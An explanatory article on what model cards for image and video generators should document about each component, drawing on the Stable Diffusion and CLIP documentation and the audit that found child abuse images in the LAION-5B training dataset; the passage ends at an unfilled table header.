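# Model cards for image and video generators: what to document about each component, and whether it helps safety review

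## How an image generator is put together and what a model card is

An image generator is software that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most generators consist of several machine-learning models that run one after another, and different organisations may have trained them on different data. A component is any part that a developer trained separately or can replace separately. Video generators are built in broadly the same way but produce a sequence of frames instead of a single picture.

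A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the format in 2018 and illustrated it with models that each did one job. Developers now publish cards for generators too. A card's usefulness for judging a generator's safety depends partly on which components it covers.

### From prompt to picture

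The most common design is latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Before generating an image, a hosted service usually runs the request through a filter, or safety classifier, which is a model that judges whether a prompt or an image breaks a policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a large language model checking requests at this point, and the service refuses any that fail. Much smaller classifiers can also do this. *InGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for image generators, used compact ones for comparison and tested on 10,000 prompts with graded labels for pornography, gore and intellectual property. Filters learn from labelled examples like these, so each reflects someone's judgement of what breaks the policy. Two measures of a filter's performance are recall, the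 share of violating items that it catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that violate the policy.

The text encoder then turns the words into numbers that steer the image. Rombach and colleagues trained their encoder jointly with the image-making network. Many developers now use an already trained language model instead, often one that handles images as well as text, and some freeze it, leaving its parameters unchanged. The Qwen team at Alibaba used its own Qwen2.5-VL. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says the team chose this model because it had already learned to relate language to images, remained strong at language, and accepted images as input, which makes editing possible. An already trained encoder brings what it learned from its training data into the image generator, and a company that downloads one may know little about that data.

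The picture itself comes from the denoiser. This network begins with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided throughout by the encoder's numbers. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator of this type, typically takes 50 steps, according to *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025). To train a denoiser, developers take an image with a caption, compress the image, add random noise and have the network predict the noise they added. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, training minimises

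$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the compressed image at noise level $t$, $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the text encoder's output and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction. Nothing in this objective separates acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones. That distinction has to come from the choice of data, from later fine-tuning or from the filters.

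The denoiser is trained on a large set of captioned images. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used 46 million image-caption pairs from the public LAION-Aesthetics collection. Its experiments varied only the text encoder, keeping the architecture, data and training recipe fixed, and a new denoiser was trained for each encoder. The text encoder is therefore a separate component, but replacing it means training a new denoiser.

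The denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, the "latent" in latent diffusion. The autoencoder compresses images during training and, at the end of a request, expands the denoiser's result into pixels. If it shrinks each side by a factor of eight, one of the settings that Rombach and colleagues tried, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. An autoencoder learns by reproducing images, so it needs no captions, and a developer can train it once and reuse it in many generators.

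A hosted service normally also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI uses a multimodal safety model to examine both the inputs and the output. Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX generators, adds filters from Hive and Microsoft to its own on the hosted version of FLUX.2, according to the model card in *FLUX.2 dev*, Unsloth's mirror of the downloadable model. Filters can also sit inside the generator, as in *InGuard*, which placed one classifier on the text encoder's output and another on the half-finished latent.

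The last step is the watermark, a pattern in the pixels that viewers cannot see but a matching detector can read. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which a separate encoder adds after generation, so it works with any generator. OpenAI now puts Google DeepMind's watermark on ChatGPT images, alongside C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin.

Developers often borrow parts for the core of the generator too. The launch announcement *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from the French company Mistral coupled to Black Forest Labs' own image-making transformer. Black Forest Labs also released its autoencoder separately, under a more permissive licence than the 32-billion-parameter downloadable generator. The official *FLUX.2-dev* repository keeps the text encoder, transformer and autoencoder in separate folders, and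 sample code on the model card lets a user run the transformer on a home graphics card while the text encoder runs on a remote server. A table in *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) shows that Ovis-Image, a generator of roughly ten billion parameters, contains an autoencoder from an earlier FLUX model. The autoencoder accounts for less than one per cent of the parameters, but every picture goes through it.

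A component's own test scores can be a poor guide to how well it works inside a generator. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) compared several text encoders and autoencoders and chose Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B with the FLUX.2 autoencoder. A newer encoder, Qwen3.5-4B, had scored higher on public tests of image understanding, but training with it took significantly longer to converge. This finding is about training, not safety, but it is a reason for caution about safety scores supplied with a component.

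Another difficulty is that a component's own report can describe a slightly different version from the one in the generator. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists three components: a frozen Qwen3-VL, an autoencoder and a diffusion transformer. The autoencoder line has its own report, *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote there that Qwen-Image-2.0 contains an intermediate variant.

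Not every generator divides so clearly into separate components. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts models that both interpret and produce images by how closely they integrate the two tasks. Chameleon and Emu3 convert images into discrete units, which a single transformer generates the same way it generates words. BAGEL also uses one transformer for text and images but generates the image by diffusion. Qwen-Image is less integrated, with a vision-language model feeding a separate diffusion network. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes newer designs that apply a form of diffusion to text and image units from one shared vocabulary. The most integrated systems have no separate text encoder to document, though they can still have filters and a watermark outside the model.

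OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 does not describe the architecture, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many models generate the image. Image generators are also gaining components around the image model. For example, ChatGPT Images 2.0 introduced a "thinking mode" that adds a reasoning stage and live web search (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, 2026).

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

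Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one to two pages with nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date, version, type and licence
- intended use, including uses for which the model is unsuitable
- factors that may change performance, such as demographic group, camera or lighting
- metrics, with the thresholds for a decision
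- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, broken down by the chosen factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted developers to report results by group. Research on commercial gender classifiers had found near-perfect accuracy for lighter-skinned men but error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women, a gap hidden by an overall average. They therefore asked for results on each group and on combinations of groups, such as age together with gender. Their first example was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Their second example was a classifier of toxic comments. An early version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

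Both examples do one measurable task. Annotators can decide whether a face is smiling, count the errors and compare the counts. Each example also has one training-data entry. But Mitchell and colleagues said that the framework could document any trained model and that developers should adapt the sections. They also said that a card need not reveal proprietary techniques, and that it could give basic facts about the distribution of the training data where full detail is not feasible.

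A datasheet documents a dataset, much as a model card documents a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions about each stage of a dataset's life: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how they intend to distribute and maintain it. Several questions apply directly to image generators, such as whether the people pictured consented and whether they can withdraw their consent. The name comes from electronics, where every part comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Gebru and colleagues noted that a circuit's behaviour can be very different from the roles of its parts, and that small variations in one part can have serious consequences for the whole circuit. The analogy therefore supports documenting each part, but it also suggests that documenting the parts alone is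 not enough. They added that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

A system card covers a whole deployed product, including the model, filters and policies. An earlier example of this approach is FactSheets, a 2019 proposal for suppliers to describe AI services, which may combine several models. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes the checks on prompts, uploaded images and outputs, then reports an end-to-end test, which tests the finished product with all filters running. Each test prompt results in a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image shown to the user. The card's one short paragraph on training data lists broad sources such as public web content, material from partners and contributions from users.

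### Fitting the format to a generator

An image generator's output can't be checked against a single correct answer, because thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for a fishing boat. To measure an error rate, somebody has to choose the test prompts and decide who judges the results. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. Black Forest Labs relied on human labellers. Their figures are hard to compare without the prompts and the grading rules, and the 2018 template has no specific place for either. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for standard test reports, also notes that the template lacks a dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

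Training data poses a different problem because a generator has several sets of it. The current *Annotated Model Card Template* from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, has one field for a base model and one for training data, where it advises writing one or two sentences. Google's *Explore a model card* also has a single entry for training data, in the model summary. FLUX.2 shows what can be left out. Its card describes how Black Forest Labs filtered its data to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. But the copy of the card that Unsloth republished has no entry for the Mistral encoder or its training data. The European Open Source AI Index, a public register of how open AI models are, lists a model card for FLUX.2 dev but no datasheet.

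Filters are often separate from the model that the card describes. FLUX.2 dev is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and alter them. Black Forest Labs supplies filters in the same repository, and its licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand, but the parameters work without either. They also work without the watermark, which the sample code adds. Test results with every filter on are therefore a poor guide to how a copy behaves with the filters off, and results for the model alone overstate the danger of a service with good safeguards. A card has to make clear whether its results are for the model alone or for the model with its filters on.

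### Who reads the documents

In a safety review, a developer, deployer, auditor or regulator judges whether a system is safe enough to release or use. The developer has to decide whether to release a particular version. Releasing an open-weight model is nearly irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack early, intermediate and final versions of its FLUX.2 models, as well as rival models, with nearly 4,000 prompts in total. A developer making this kind of release decision needs results for each version and some idea of which component to fix.

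A deployer building a product on someone else's model needs to know what it must add before the public can use it. The FLUX.2 dev licence covers part of this, and Black Forest Labs reserves the right to check at random that known deployers have filters or manual review in place. The deployer still has to find out what the supplied filters miss.

An auditor needs the exact versions, settings and prompts the developer used to independently test whether its claims hold up. OpenAI cautions that its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 apply to a fixed set of test prompts and to the model and safeguard configurations it tested, so an auditor with a later configuration may be testing a different system.

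A regulator asks whether the companies have met their legal duties and, if not, which one is responsible. If one firm supplied the encoder, another supplied the denoiser and a third switched off the filter, the answer may depend on records that no single company holds.

People hold four main views about what documentation should do for these readers. Some want a card to cover every component's origin, training data, tests and limits, because a fault can enter through any of them. Others prefer to document the whole system, since people encounter the finished product and its filters together. A more sceptical group argues that documents prove little without outside checks, and Mitchell and colleagues partly conceded this when they wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". A fourth group thinks developers should limit what they publish, because details about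 data and filters can also help people defeat the safeguards.

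## The case for documenting every component

People who want a card to cover every component argue that a generator's faults often come from a single component. The training data may contain illegal pictures, for example, or the text encoder may represent a word's meaning in a distorted way. Developers reuse these components in other products, which then have the same faults. A reviewer who tests only the finished generator may find that it makes bad pictures, but will struggle to work out why, or which other products have the same problem. A component-level card, which has an entry for every component, at least gives the reviewer a place to start looking.

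It is hard to trace a problem to one component from the outside, as a result for Stable Diffusion's output filter illustrates. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), a study of demographic bias, found that women accounted for 35% of the original images but 52% of the filter's "unsafe" labels. The filter may be too quick to flag women, or the generator may sexualise them, in which case the filter is working and the training data needs attention. The totals fit both explanations, which would require quite different repairs.

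When a training dataset is public, researchers can also examine it for the cause of a model's bias. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the same ambiguous prompt for 50 countries, generated 100 images for each, and counted the nudes with a separate classifier. Some ethnic terms were closely associated with nudity. The paper attributes this to the amount of such content in LAION-5B, the public collection that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg News finding that 20% of the training captions for "Latina" included explicit terms. The cause isn't certain, because a controlled test would need a second model trained without those images, but the evidence points to the dataset, which somebody could fix.

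### Stable Diffusion v1 and CLIP

Stable Diffusion v1 came out in 2022, and newer generators have long since overtaken it. It is still a good test of the argument, because its developers named its main parts and several of those parts have cards of their own. One model, CLIP, turns up repeatedly. CLIP is a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together so that a picture and its caption would produce similar lists of numbers. The similarity between an image $x$ and a caption $y$ is

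$$s(x, y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

where $f$ is the image network and $g$ is the text network. A higher score means that, by CLIP's measure, the caption fits the picture better.

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* identifies the model's text encoder as the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, which CompVis kept fixed during training. It gives the training data as LAION-2B(en), the English part of LAION-5B, and lists the number of training steps on each subset. The card covers the autoencoder more briefly, giving its compression factor and noting that it loses some detail, but has no separate entry for its training data. It also warns that LAION-5B includes adult images and that the data are unsuitable for products unless developers add further safeguards. This tells deployers that they need some kind of safeguard, but not which safeguards would be enough.

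OpenAI was stricter about the encoder, and its *Model Card* for CLIP puts any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. Each task needed its own testing because CLIP's performance varied a lot with the categories it was given. When OpenAI had CLIP sort photographs of people into categories that included crime-related and animal ones, it found significant disparities by race and gender, which shifted when it changed the categories. This matters to anyone who builds a safety filter from CLIP, because designing a filter means choosing categories. OpenAI also said that it would not release the training data and did not intend it to be the basis of any deployed model.

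CompVis also described Stable Diffusion v1 as a research model, so its card doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's. But CompVis did not pass on OpenAI's restriction, so a deployer who read only the generator's card would not have known about it. CLIP is still popular. In August 2026, Hugging Face showed 6.4 million monthly downloads of ViT-L/14, and in July it showed 23.7 million of the smaller ViT-B/32, which has the same warning in OpenAI's *Model Card*. These counts include both research and deployment, so they don't measure how many people ignored the warning.

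The output filter has the least documentation of the three components, even though CompVis made the safety of a product depend on additional mechanisms like this one. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent model and describes the filter's use as identifying NSFW ("not safe for work", mostly sexual) images. Under description, developer, licence, training data and test results, the only entry is "More information needed". Most of the section on bias is text that OpenAI wrote about CLIP, with no results for the filter itself. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public red-teaming exercise, the filter flagged only 40% of the images that people judged unsafe, and it looks mainly for sexual content.

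CLIP had also shaped the training data that CompVis used. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION, a German non-profit, built the collection. The team began with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP to score how well each English caption matched its image, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.28. For other languages they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. The filtering removed around 90% of the images and left 5.85 billion pairs. The team acknowledged that by selecting with CLIP they "also incur its flaws and model biases".

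Schuhmann and colleagues also used CLIP for other tasks, including filtering out illegal images, tagging sexual ones and picking out an "aesthetic" subset, the kind of data on which CompVis trained later versions of Stable Diffusion v1. An earlier classifier that did not use CLIP caught 96% of sexual images and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones in their published tests, but the team had since moved to one that did use CLIP.

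| Job | Version of CLIP | Where a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing image-caption pairs for the dataset | ViT-B/32, plus a multilingual version | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| Tagging sexual images in the dataset | ViT-L/14 | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| Turning the user's prompt into numbers | ViT-L/14 | CompVis, generator's card |
| Checking the finished picture | ViT-L/14 | CompVis, filter's card |

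Each of these facts is public, but a reader has to open at least three documents to notice that one family of models did all four jobs.

### How shared parts can fail together

Suppose CLIP cannot distinguish some kind of violent picture from a harmless one. If a developer uses CLIP-based tags to clean the training data, those pictures will stay in, and the denoiser will learn to generate them. An output filter that uses the same image network will then let the generated pictures through. The same weakness defeats both safeguards, even though they appear to be independent.

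This changes the arithmetic of a safety review. Let $U$ be the event that the generator makes an unsafe image and $M$ the event that the filter misses it. Then

$$P(\text{user sees an unsafe image}) = P(U)\,P(M \mid U)$$

A reviewer with separate cards for a generator and its filter can't reliably calculate how often unsafe images get through, even if every number in both cards is correct. The filter's miss rate comes from a standard test set, and the filter may miss more of the unsafe images that this particular generator makes. To take invented numbers, if 2% of prompts produce an unsafe image and the filter misses 10% of unsafe test images, multiplying the two gives a rate of 0.2%. But if the filter misses half of this generator's unsafe images, the true rate is 1%, five times higher.

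It is unclear how much this mattered for Stable Diffusion v1, because the cards have no figures on how often the parts' errors coincided. The overlap may have been modest, since the encoder uses CLIP's text network and the filter uses its image network. An end-to-end test would directly measure how often both parts fail together, at least for the prompts it includes. The component entries would then help a deployer act on the result. A deployer who wants a second filter should probably choose one that doesn't derive from CLIP, and can only do so if the cards name the parent models, as the safety checker's card does.

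A component can also affect components built later. In *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, Beaumont (2022) announced new, larger CLIP models that LAION and its collaborators had trained on the data selected by OpenAI's CLIP, and suggested that an improved CLIP could improve generators like Stable Diffusion. The card for one of these models, *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14*, repeats OpenAI's notice that all deployed use is out of scope, and also lists conditioning image generators as a downstream use. A developer who adopted this encoder would inherit some effects of the original CLIP's data selection without ever running the original.

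A model card is incomplete if it lists only the parts that run when a user types a prompt. The model that selected the training data never runs in the product, and a reward model, which scores pictures during training so that the generator learns to make higher-scoring ones, may not either. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examines demographic disparities that reward models may introduce into image generators. It also cautions that distilled generators, which learn to imitate a slower "teacher" model in fewer steps, have bias issues of their own. A card that aims to cover every component would need entries for these models too.

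### The abuse images in LAION-5B

The most serious fault anyone has traced to a component of Stable Diffusion was in its training data. People who worked with LAION-5B had discussed inappropriate images in it for some time, but nobody had counted them. The technology news site 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders showed they knew their datasets might contain CSAM.

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, set out to measure the problem in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He started in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in the public captions, Fortune (2023) reported.

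Thiel's team had to do this without viewing any abuse images. They sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The sample from the tip produced no matches. They then tried entries that LAION's tags rated most likely to be sexual and found matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked these, and the team searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones. In one part of the dataset, 27 initial matches led to 2,773 further results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, supplied a classifier that could detect abuse images not yet in any database. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied fingerprints for finding exact copies of known images.

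The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the study covered more than 32 million entries, a small part of the dataset. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) of the Associated Press wrote that the study found more than 3,200 suspected images and that outside organisations validated about 1,000 of them. The exact count was 1,008.

Thiel considered this an undercount. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links his team checked were already dead, and that his "gut feeling" was that the true number might be two to five times higher. LAION disagreed. It later compared the whole dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints and link records from child-protection organisations, plus Thiel's own, and found 2,236 matches. LAION (2024) called this a strict upper bound on links to known material, since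 many of the links were probably dead by then. LAION's figure is the better estimate for images those organisations already knew about. However, it relied on exact fingerprints, which fail if someone has merely resized a picture, and it could not count images no organisation had recorded, so it doesn't rule out Thiel's guess.

The failure can also be traced to how the dataset was filtered. LAION had tried to remove illegal images with keywords and its own CLIP-based analysis. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords were legal concepts, which a model of this kind doesn't really recognise. In his view, LAION could have filtered out all the known images during collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION later wrote that current filters alone were not reliable enough, and advised anyone building a dataset from the web to obtain fingerprint lists from expert organisations.

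LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) said the removal was temporary and made "in an abundance of caution". It later complained that Stanford had known about the findings for weeks or months, while LAION heard about them from Bloomberg only a day before publication. It said earlier notice would have let it act sooner.

If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a directory of those images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that the comparison no longer singles out the illegal ones. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after working with C3P, Stanford and the Internet Watch Foundation. The new version has about 5.5 billion pairs and omits all 2,236 matched links, including Thiel's 1,008. A stricter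 edition also drops most sexual content. LAION still advises against using either edition to make products. The issue also extends to video, since LAION's *News & releases* page now offers a 13-million-hour open video dataset.

### Whether naming the data helped

Thiel told Hendrix that his team could do the analysis only because the developers had been open about their training material. Two disclosures were necessary. LAION had published its links, captions and tags, which made the search possible, and CompVis had named LAION in its model card, which connected the result to Stable Diffusion. If CompVis had named a private dataset, outsiders would have had nothing to search. This is the case with CLIP, because OpenAI withheld the data. Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and said that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information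 about their training.

*Child abuse images found in AI training data* (Axios, 2023) presented the discovery as an extreme example of developers lacking or not sharing clear records of their data. This seems slightly unfair to Stable Diffusion v1's developers, because their records were clear enough to check, while developers who disclosed less escaped the same scrutiny.

The finding also mattered for Google's first Imagen model, for which Google had confirmed using LAION data, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Schuhmann and colleagues specify that this was LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection that Thiel did not examine. Thiel's result therefore doesn't establish that Imagen's data contained abuse images, but it gave anyone reviewing Imagen a good reason to ask whether the data did.

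A serious objection is that naming the data did not prevent the harm. LAION-5B had been public for more than 20 months when Thiel published his report. CompVis, OpenAI and LAION had all warned against using their work in products, but people did so anyway. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by the end of 2023. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make explicit images of schoolchildren. *Generative ML and CSAM*, an earlier joint report by Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, had already found, without an audit of the training data, that people were using open models to produce CSAM.

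Cleaning the dataset didn't repair the models either. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that retraining from scratch can be prohibitively expensive, and that the person who discovers a problem may have no influence over the original developer. They also note that a dataset free of CSAM does not guarantee a safe model, because a generator can combine adult content with ordinary pictures of children. They write that most AI-generated abuse material still comes from open models.

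Thiel responded by asking for more transparency, including public audits of the data behind closed models. The disclosures in this case led LAION to withdraw and clean the dataset, and other groups can use the new version to clean their own copies. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* encourages developers and hosting sites to remove affected models. Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, took version 1.5 off Hugging Face in 2024, though it is unclear whether the report prompted this. But all of this happened after the models had spread, and nobody could recall the copies.

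The stronger argument for component-level cards is that they could help reviewers find problems early. A card could record whether the developer had checked the training data against lists of known abuse images, who supplied the lists and when. Kale and colleagues want the law to require developers to disclose whether they did such filtering. The entry would take a line or two and give an abuser little useful information. In 2022, an honest entry for LAION-5B would have described keywords and a CLIP-based filter, but no lists from a child-protection organisation. A child-safety specialist could have spotted that gap before anyone trained on the data. Somebody would still have had to delay the release because of it, and people will use a component even when its documentation is missing, as they did with Stable Diffusion's filter, whose card is mostly blank.

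## What a component-level card should list

No existing template covers everything a reviewer would want to know about the parts of an image generator. Hugging Face's model card template describes one model at a time. EvalCards and Fairness Cards, two newer proposals, deal mainly with tests. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the parts in a software product, with their versions and origins. They document a part's origin best. A full list has to combine fields from all five and add a few that none has, mostly about filters and about replacing parts.

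An entry is useful if a reader could act on it or show that it is wrong. "Trained on diverse public data" allows neither.

### Fields for every component

The text encoder, denoiser, autoencoder, filters and watermark each need an entry. So does any model used only in training, such as a reward model or the model that selected the data. Each entry has the same six fields.

| Field | Question it answers | Useful entry | Empty entry |
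|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, version and file hash | Is this the part the developer tested? | Name, release date and a hash for each file of parameters | "Latest version" |
| Developer and licence | Who can fix it, and may we use it this way? | Company, contact, exact licence, conditions that pass to users | "Open source" |
| Parent model and changes | Whose faults might it have? | Exact parent version, and whether the developer froze it or trained it further, and on what | "Built on a leading language model" |
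| Training data | What could it have learned? | Each source with its size, collection dates, filters and the filters' measured error | "Public data, filtered for safety" |
| Intended and excluded uses | Is our product outside the limits? | Named uses, plus exclusions from the parent's card | "Please use responsibly" |
| Tests and known failures | How does it go wrong, and how often? | Prompts, settings, number of samples, grader, results, examples of failures | "Strong safety performance" |

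Software computes a hash from a file's contents, so changing even one parameter changes the hash. This makes a hash much more exact than a version name. Comparing hashes would have shown at once that the autoencoder inside Qwen-Image-2.0 is not quite the one described in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*. But saving the same parameters in another format also changes the hash, so the parent field still has to record whether the parameters changed.

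Borrowed components are hard to document because the people who trained them work elsewhere. Hugging Face expects a card to draw on a developer who ran the training, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic", someone skilled at analysing how technology and society interact. A company that downloads a text encoder has nobody who ran its training, but it can link to the original card, list what is missing from that card, and copy the uses the original developer ruled out. CompVis left out OpenAI's rule against deploying CLIP, which it could have stated in one line in the uses field.

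Training data needs the most detail. Collection dates show which checks were possible, since lists of known abuse images grow, and a dataset that passed a check in 2023 might fail the same check today. A filter's measured error shows how much the filtering achieved. If a developer collects $N$ images, a share $\pi$ of them are sexual, and the filter has recall $r$, then the number of sexual images left in the dataset is

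$$N\pi(1-r)$$

Suppose a developer filters a billion images, 1% of them sexual, with the accuracy published for LAION's earlier filter (96% recall, with 8% of harmless images wrongly flagged). The filter would miss about 400,000 sexual images and remove about 79 million harmless ones. The developer could truthfully write "We filtered the data for sexual content" without disclosing either number. The discarded images matter too, because a filter that wrongly flags too many ordinary pictures of women will leave fewer of them in the dataset.

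Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results, and designed EvalCards to fill the gaps they found. Each score on an EvalCard needs its benchmark, its metric and the way the developer prompted the model. The card also has rows for outside risk assessments, with the assessor's name and a link to the report. The team filled in cards for three language models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the rows for safety tests and outside assessments contain only "N.A." For a version of OLMo 2, the safety row lists a benchmark and a score of 80.6 but no metric, so readers can't tell from the card what the score measures.

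A test entry should also include its prompts, because they can determine the result. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026), Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the wording, the random seed and the type of writing, and counted stereotyped keywords. The rate exceeded a 5% warning threshold for all four groups when the model continued a story, but stayed below it for all four when the model wrote a human-resources memo. Testing only one of these types of writing would therefore have given a misleading result.

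This experiment used text, but the paper cites earlier work in which changing "a person" to "one person" in prompts shifted the demographics of pictures from two image generators, SDXL and DALL·E 3. Vladimirova and colleagues therefore propose a Fairness Card that records the families of prompts, the seeds, the number of samples, the scoring method and the treatment of refusals. An audit that drops refusals will miss a filter that blocks harmless requests about one group, because the filter produces no bad pictures.

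### Extra fields for safety classifiers

A safety classifier enforces a policy that somebody wrote, at a strictness that somebody chose. Its card needs six more fields.

| Field | Question it answers | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Does it block what we want to block? | The labellers' instructions, with borderline cases | "Detects NSFW content" |
| Threshold | How strict is it as supplied? | The score at which it blocks, with results at several other scores | "Optimised threshold" |
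| Recall | How much does it miss? | Share of violating items caught, for each category | "High accuracy" |
| False-positive rate | How many harmless requests will it block? | Share of harmless items flagged | "Minimal disruption" |
| Test set | Do these results apply to our generator? | Source, size, share of violating items, labellers, and whether any images came from this generator | "Internal benchmark" |
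| Results by group | Does it treat some people's pictures as more suspect? | Both error rates for each group, with the number of images | "Tested for fairness" |

Most classifiers produce a score and block anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless pictures. A recall figure is close to meaningless without its threshold, since any such filter can reach 100% recall by blocking everything.

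The list has the false-positive rate instead of precision because precision depends on how common violations are in the test set. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of violating images,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has 98% precision on a test set where half the images violate the policy. On a service where only 1% do, its precision falls to 31%, so most of the images it blocks are harmless. A deployer can work out the precision for its own service from the recall and false-positive rate, but not from the developer's precision figure alone.

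The card should also list the number of test images. If a filter catches all 50 violating images in a test, its true miss rate could still be around 6%, because with no misses in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly $3/n$. Results for small groups are even less certain, since a test set of a few thousand images may have only a handful of violating ones for such a group. Outsiders can't repeat the test of a CSAM classifier, because the images are illegal to possess, but its card can still list the counts and who labelled the images.

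### Fields for the joined system

A reviewer also needs to know how the components connect, including any text or settings between them. For example, *i1* (2026), a study of open recipes for image generators, describes how Qwen-Image puts an instruction before the user's prompt, asking for a description of colours, shapes, textures and so on. The software runs the instruction and prompt through the text encoder together, then discards the encoder's outputs for the instruction.

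The study used the same procedure with two newer encoders. With Qwen3-VL-2B, scores rose slightly on all three tests, for example from 82.29 to 82.82 on DPG, which tests how well a model follows detailed prompts. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the DPG score rose and the other two fell. The differences are small, some may be due to chance, and the tests did not cover safety. Still, a card that names the encoder but omits the instruction doesn't fully describe what Qwen-Image's developers tested.

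A generator usually still works without its output filter or watermark, but it breaks without its text encoder. For each removable part, the card should list who can remove it and give results with and without it. Parts are also distributed separately. Unsloth AI's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed version of Alibaba's current downloadable generator, contains only the denoiser. Users have to add an autoencoder and a text encoder, and these may differ from the original developer's.

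The last system field lists the tests that somebody has to repeat after a change. A developer could start from something like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New text encoder, or new text around the prompt | Prompt-following, any filter that reads the encoder's output, end-to-end test |
| Denoiser trained further or compressed | Rate of unsafe images, output filter's recall on the new images, end-to-end test |
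| New autoencoder | Image quality, output filter, watermark detection |
| New filter or threshold | Recall, false-positive rate, results by group, end-to-end test |
| New watermark | Detection after resizing and compression |

The table is based on how the parts depend on each other. A classifier on the text encoder's output, like the one in *InGuard*, is trained on one particular encoder's output, so replacing the encoder could make the classifier useless even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. Less obviously, training the denoiser further can lower the output filter's recall without changing the filter's parameters, if the new images look different from the ones in the filter's test set.

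### Which templates have these fields

| Field | Hugging Face | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 | EvalCards | Fairness Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
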